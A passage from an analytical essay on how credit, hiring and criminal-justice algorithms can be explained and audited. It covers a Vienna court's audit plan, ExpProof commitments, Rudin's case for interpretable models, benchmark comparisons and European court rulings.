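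The closest thing to such a test is the plan that an expert drew up for the Vienna court, which the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) included in its questions to the Court of Justice. It goes well beyond the list of other people's scores:

1. D&B must state a formula that produces CK's recorded score from her data.
2. It must list at least 100 other scores from the same calculation, and say when and for whom it produced each one.
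3. It must document all of these cases in the same way as CK's, or ask the court to select a smaller number, though no fewer than 25.
4. It must justify in detail every score that differs from the formula's result.
5. If doubts remain, an expert must get access to the systems that calculated the scores.

Suppose D&B supplied a surrogate formula that gives the right score for CK and for 95% of other people. If the court checked 25 randomly chosen cases, it would have a 72% chance of finding at least one mismatch (1 − 0.95²⁵). With 100 cases, the chance would be over 99%. D&B could try to hide the mismatches by inventing scores that fit the formula, but it has to name the customers who received the scores, so the court could ask them for their copies.

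Only the fifth step could expose a surrogate that gives the right score for everyone. The plan therefore requires inside access only when comparing outputs is not enough, but an examiner would first have to notice a reason for doubt.

The Vienna court intended to impose the plan on D&B, with a penalty for each day it failed to comply. The Court of Justice's later judgment makes it unlikely that CK will receive all of this material herself, since it contains other people's data and possibly trade secrets. But the Vienna court could still demand the material and make the comparison for her.

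### Proving the calculation without revealing the model

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues built ExpProof, a cryptographic system meant to let applicants check part of an explanation without relying on an authority. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from its model's parameters. The string reveals nothing about the parameters, and no other set of parameters can match it. The lender then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the applicant that it did a particular calculation with the committed parameters, again without revealing them.

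For each applicant, the lender returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof. A dishonest lender could pick altered copies of the applicant's file that lead LIME to a convenient explanation. ExpProof prevents this by generating the copies from two random numbers. The lender chooses one and commits to it in advance, and the applicant provides the other. The proof shows that the committed model produced the output for every copy and that LIME's formula fits those outputs almost as well as possible. The lender can also commit to LIME's settings, such as how nearby copies are weighted, so that it cannot change them after seeing the results.

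A proof takes much longer to produce than to check. In tests with 300 altered copies per explanation, a server with 64 processors needed up to about 1.5 minutes for each proof. The applicant's computer would download at most about 13 kilobytes and could verify the proof in 0.12 seconds. If a lender refused 10,000 people a day and each proof took 1.17 minutes, the average for one version of LIME, it would need more than eight such servers running continuously. The tests also used tiny models, with only 16 units in each layer of the neural networks and five or six decision trees in each random forest. Converting the networks to a form that the cryptography could handle made them about one percentage point less accurate. The same method would require much more computation for a model of the size that large lenders use.

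A valid proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's explanation is faithful. For example, ExpProof would certify the misleading equal scores that LIME gives the two flags. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could train a model to discriminate while producing innocuous explanations, then commit to that model. Preventing this would require a separate proof about how the lender trained the model. The applicant must also trust that the inputs were true and that everyone received the same commitment. A public register could ensure the latter.

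Commitments could be useful even without the expensive proofs. A lender could publish one for each new version of its model and for each day's decision log, at almost no cost. An examiner arriving two years later could check the lender's files against the published strings, so the lender could not substitute a cleaner model or rewrite the log unnoticed. The lender could still have logged something false on the day, so the examiner would also compare a sample of entries with the letters applicants had kept.

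## Should the law require interpretable models instead?

An examiner with a readable rule and the applicant's file can check a stated reason in minutes, without surrogate models or cryptographic proofs. Rudin therefore wanted the law to govern which models organisations use, as well as what they tell people afterwards. She proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

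Even Rudin's ban would let a lender keep a black box that predicts better than an interpretable model. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) argues for a stricter rule, that any AI used in criminal justice must be transparent, because a defendant cannot cross-examine an opaque system. That argument applies however accurate the system is, while Rudin's ban depends on showing that two models perform equally well, which is harder than it sounds.

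### Who would have to prove what

Rudin would make the organisations that build and sell black boxes show that no transparent model could do the same job before they could offer one. She suggests that selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising. It makes sense to put the burden on vendors, since they have the data and the engineers, while a refused applicant has only their own file and a refusal letter. But a vendor cannot prove that no such model exists, because there are far more possible models than anyone could try. A court could realistically ask only for evidence of a serious search, such as which kinds of interpretable model the vendor tried, on what data and with how much effort. A competitor or consumer group could then try to build a better interpretable model, if a regulator gave it access to the same data.

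The burden of proof would decide many cases, because test data are often too limited to show whether a black box is more accurate than an interpretable model. Suppose a black box and a points table give different answers for 20% of people. To measure the difference in their accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 7,700 cases (1.96² × 0.2 ÷ 0.01²). An employer with records of only 500 past hires can measure it to within about four points. Neither the employer nor a rejected applicant could then show whether the black box is better, so whoever had to prove it would lose.

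The law would also have to define "equally well". Two models can be right equally often overall while one is worse for young applicants, or worse at ranking people by risk. The law would also have to set how large a gap in performance is acceptable. If it required exactly the same performance, a vendor could keep a black box that was more accurate by only a tenth of a percentage point, or 100 decisions in every 100,000. If a regulator instead tolerated a gap of one point, it would accept up to 1,000 extra mistakes per 100,000 decisions in return for a model people can read. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but Rudin's case for the ban rests on the claim that it is usually unnecessary.

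The reporting duty would avoid the need to set a margin, since readers could judge the gap for themselves. Its weakness is that the vendor would run the comparison. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to make vendors careful. But she also complains that machine-learning researchers make their own methods look better by tuning rival methods poorly, and a vendor with a product to sell has at least as much reason to do that.

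### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known evidence that readable models can compete comes from CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules. From the Broward County records that ProPublica had used to study COMPAS, CORELS produced this model of who would be arrested within two years:

| Step | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aged 18 to 20 and male | Arrest |
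| 2 | Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| 3 | Otherwise, more than three prior offences | Arrest |
| 4 | Everyone else | No arrest |

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the loss of accuracy that the analyst will accept to make the list one rule shorter. With λ = 0.005, a further rule must correct at least half a percentage point of the past cases to earn its place. The program can also prove that no other list built from the same conditions does better by this measure. So a vendor could in fact show that no rule list of a given kind beats its black box on the training data, though not that every other kind of interpretable model fails too.

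*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which introduced CORELS, compared such lists with COMPAS using the records of 6,907 people. Its lists differ slightly from Rudin's, with an age band of 21 to 22 instead of 21 to 23. The researchers split the records into ten parts, then built ten lists, each from nine parts, and tested each list on the part left out. On average, the lists were right for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%. In a test group of about 690 people, that is a difference of three or four predictions, well within the variation from one group to the next. Both also wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for black defendants than for white ones.

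Neither method is impressive, since predicting "no arrest" for everybody would have been right about 54% of the time. The comparison also reduces COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or a no, which discards some of its information, and COMPAS is probably fairly simple. The result is therefore good evidence that this county gained no accuracy from using a secret model, but weaker evidence about how readable rules compare with the most complex machine-learning models.

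### Newer comparisons on tables of data

Most lending and hiring models work on tables, with one row per person and one column per fact. The strongest interpretable models for such data are usually additive. An additive model has a curve for each input. It reads a number off each curve at the applicant's value and adds the numbers up. A lender can print the curves and see, for example, that risk rises steeply up to a debt of €10,000 and then levels off. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. It concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

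A larger and more recent test is less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets that researchers had used to compare methods, and kept only the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met its other standards. It ranks methods with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A lead of 400 points means that a method should beat its rival on about 91% of datasets, but doesn't show how large each win is. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ranking as it stood this autumn, with 99 entries. The last column below shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average, than the error of the method in that row.

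| Method | Type | Elo rating | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Black box, a large neural network trained in advance on many tables | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM | Black box, many decision trees added together | 1,411 | 17% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) | Additive model, with some pairs of inputs combined | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear model | Each input multiplied by a fixed weight | 988 | 34% |

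LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, but usually not by much. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error measure is based on how often a model ranks a pair of people in the wrong order, for example by rating a borrower who repaid as riskier than one who defaulted. If the EBM misranks 20 pairs in 100, then going by the averages in the table, LightGBM would misrank roughly 19 and Kumo-Tabular roughly 17. A regulator might overlook the gap between the EBM and LightGBM, but could hardly treat the EBM and Kumo-Tabular as equally accurate.

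Several details affect how far these figures apply to lending. The EBM's rating comes from a blend of many EBMs, which is harder to read than a single one, and with default settings the EBM rates only 1,192. But 13 of the 51 datasets involve predicting a quantity, such as a price, instead of a category. The EBM does especially badly on those, 365 points behind LightGBM, so its disadvantage in yes-or-no decisions is probably smaller than the table indicates. The ranking also averages over many fields, so it does not establish how the models compare at predicting loan defaults.

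The evidence from credit scoring supports Rudin more. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead, won a prize, and reported no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on FICO's data. Almost two decades earlier, Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at FICO, had found that his large but readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights.

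How well interpretable models perform also depends on which ones the analyst tries. *XNNTab* (2025) compares simple models with XGBoost, another black box made of many trees, on seven datasets. It reports macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a single decision tree scored 0.932. Under Rudin's reporting duty, a vendor that tried only logistic regression on the second dataset could truthfully report that its interpretable model scored far below XGBoost, even though a decision tree would have closed most of the gap. A useful rule would have to name several kinds of interpretable model that vendors must try.

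Simple additive models have trouble when inputs matter mainly in combination, such as when high debt is risky for people with insecure jobs but harmless for everyone else. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance on such data, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

Some researchers try to narrow the gap by making part of an accurate black-box model readable. The models in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) predict by weighting past cases, and people can inspect the weights. Across 55 datasets, the best model averaged 82.87% accuracy, against 83.33% for the leading black-box version. A refused loan applicant could learn which earlier borrowers had the most weight in the prediction. But a neural network still determines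 which borrowers resemble the applicant, so whether the model counts as interpretable depends on how the law defines the term.

### Why one dataset can have many good models

If readable models often do nearly as well as complex ones, there should be a reason. Rudin's explanation starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For many datasets, very different models make almost equally few mistakes. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

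error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin traces the Rashomon effect to noise, where people with identical files can have different outcomes. If 20% of the borrowers with a certain file default, no model can predict from the file which ones will. Chance also makes models harder to compare. A model with a true error rate of 20% could easily show an error rate anywhere from 17.5% to 22.5% on 1,000 past loans. A complicated model tends to learn some of this noise as if it were a pattern, and then does worse on new applicants. Analysts therefore choose from simpler models, a larger share of which look about equally good.

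*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric argument that a large Rashomon set, meaning a large set of good models, is likely to include models people can read. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set is big enough to hold four separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple model, so at least four good models are simple.

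The argument is sound only if simple models can come close to the complex ones, which they cannot do when, for example, debt matters only for people in insecure jobs. It also proves that a good simple model exists but not how to find it. A regulator could rely on the argument to presume that interpretable models will do well on noisy problems, but the vendor would still have to try them.

When many models are about equally accurate, the choice between them can change the prediction for a particular person. In the CORELS experiment, seven of the ten samples produced lists like the one above. The lists from the other three also included a rule predicting arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The two kinds of list are about equally accurate, but only the second predicts arrest for a 24-year-old with two prior offences. Rudin rightly regards the variety as an advantage,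 because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But the 24-year-old could read either list in full and still not find a good reason why the court had used that one.

### Images, text and language models

Rudin argues that complex neural networks have an advantage on images and language because these data lack noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a better model can keep improving towards perfect accuracy. In 2025 she also wrote that such networks had made no real progress on many noisy problems, and that they can't. The tabular rankings are now some evidence against this, since neural networks trained in advance on many tables hold the top ten places, although some of the 51 datasets may contain little noise.

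For images, she proposes building interpretable parts into the network. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with patches from its training images. It might find that the head and throat both look like those of a clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons are part of the actual calculation, not an explanation produced afterwards. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. But people can see only that it rated two patches as similar, not how it judged the similarity. In a medical scan, that judgement might depend on the make of the scanner.

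Nobody has an interpretable model that can read a medical report or a letter of appeal as well as a large language model can. Rudin's ban applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists, so it would not cover these systems, however grave the decision. It could still apply to part of the process. A lender could use a language model to find late payments in a bank statement, which is a task with a right answer, and then use a points table to predict default from them, which is a noisy problem of the kind where simple models do well. Leonelli proposed a similar division for benefit claims. Some information in the documents would be lost, and the lender would have to test whether it mattered.

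### Cost, trade secrets and gaming

Interpretable models take more work to build. Finding the best short rule list or points table is a hard computing problem, and someone who knows the field has to decide what form of model its users can follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models as small as possible took significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model, and notes that CORELS found the Broward County rules in under a minute. She concedes that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. A small landlord can fairly raise that objection, but it is weaker coming from a company that sells the same software to thousands of landlords and can spread the expense.

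Rudin treats trade secrets as the biggest obstacle to interpretable models, and one that only policy can remove. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its whole business if its model were three rules that customers could copy and apply themselves. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model and then releasing it to the public. She thinks this would attract universities and charities. It could work for courts and public agencies, which have no reason to hide a good model from one another. But banks compete on how well they choose borrowers, so few would pay for a model that their rivals then got for free. Rudin acknowledges that too broad a ban on black-box models could drive companies away from useful work.

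A bank could also use an interpretable model without publishing it. Its staff and its regulator could read the rules, and each refused applicant would receive the grounds that applied. The model would still be a black box to outsiders, and Rudin points out that a very short secret model is easy to reconstruct, which gives its owner a reason to make it more complicated than necessary. But regulators would have most of what they need to check a notice, and the bank would keep some protection.

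Rudin argues that if people can game a model once they can read it, the model was probably badly designed. That may be true of credit scores based on debts and missed payments, but not of fraud detection. If a bank announces that it reviews every transfer above €5,000, thieves will send €4,900, even if the threshold was sensible.

### Do people use readable models better?

Seeing how a model works does not necessarily help people make better decisions with it, though supporters of interpretable models tend to assume it does. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's inputs and weights, while others got the same predictions without seeing how the model made them. People who saw a clear model with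 few inputs were better at working out what it would predict. However, they did not follow its predictions more closely, and those who saw the model's workings were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similarly mixed result from a study of real policy problems. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin, but also that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

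These findings suggest that a judge or loan officer won't automatically do better with a readable model. They matter less for a legal explanation. An applicant contesting a refusal needs to establish whether the stated reason was the real one and what a correction would change, not make quick estimates with the model's help. That involves working out what the model will predict, and a short, clear model did help people do this.

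### Faithful to a bad rule

The explanation of an interpretable model can be the rule that produced the output, so it is faithful, but the rule may still be indefensible. The first line of the CORELS list predicts an arrest for every man of 18 to 20, including those who have never been in trouble. "You are 19 and male" would be an accurate, complete and faithful explanation of why a court considered someone a risk, but many people would think it a terrible reason to detain him. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* claims only that people can debate the fairness of a transparent model more easily, not that its lists are fair.

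A readable rule also gives wrong answers when its data are wrong, as with the mistyped criminal history in California. Even correct records can mislead, because they count arrests and charges. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will look more dangerous under any model, readable or not.

### Two rulings that exclude some algorithms

Two European decisions already restrict the kinds of algorithm that public bodies may use. Neither adopts Rudin's test.

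In its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, France's Constitutional Council upheld, on conditions, the part of a data protection bill that allowed public authorities to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. An authority must keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to people, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm was applied to them. The Council therefore held that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. An authority also may not rely solely on an algorithm if it could not disclose how the algorithm works without revealing certain protected secrets, such as those of national defence.

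The exclusion of self-revising algorithms does not cover a neural network that engineers train once, test and then leave unchanged. The duty to explain in detail might still rule out such a network, because an authority that could offer only a LIME approximation of it would struggle to show that it had explained how the network treated the person. But the ruling does not apply if an official genuinely takes part in the decision, and it does not bind private lenders or employers.

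The Court of Justice of the European Union drew a similar line four years later, in a case about passenger name records, the booking data that airlines must pass to national authorities. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), fundamental rights require the authorities' powers to be limited to what is strictly necessary. The authorities screen passengers partly by comparing their data with "pre-determined" criteria to pick out people for closer examination. According to IEU Monitoring's summary of the judgment, they may not use self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process".

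The Court gave two reasons, which would exclude different systems. The first was the word "pre-determined", because criteria that a system rewrites as it runs were not determined in advance. The second was opacity. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that the judges referred to paragraph 228 of the Advocate General's Opinion, the advice they receive before ruling, on this point. If nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court. A fixed black box uses pre-determined criteria but is still opaque. The operative words of the ruling mention only systems that change themselves, so a government could argue that its fixed model is lawful. A passenger could reply that the Court's reasoning about remedies applies equally to fixed models.

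| System | Rudin's ban | French ruling, if the algorithm decides alone | Passenger-data ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed black box, no more accurate than a points table | Excluded | Allowed only if the authority can explain it in detail | Not expressly excluded |
| Fixed black box, more accurate than any interpretable model | Allowed | Allowed only if the authority can explain it in detail | Not expressly excluded |
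| Points table that changes its own weights without review | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |

The two rulings protect human control over changes to the rules, whereas Rudin wants people to be able to understand the rules. The last row shows the difference, because anyone could read each night's version of the points table but no official would have approved it. Under Colorado's August draft, a deployer that cannot accurately state its reasons does not comply. The draft comes closer to Rudin's aim in one respect, because it would cover private companies and models that never change. But it would also exclude a black box that predicts better than every alternative if its deployer could not find out why it had refused someone, whereas Rudin's ban would allow that model.
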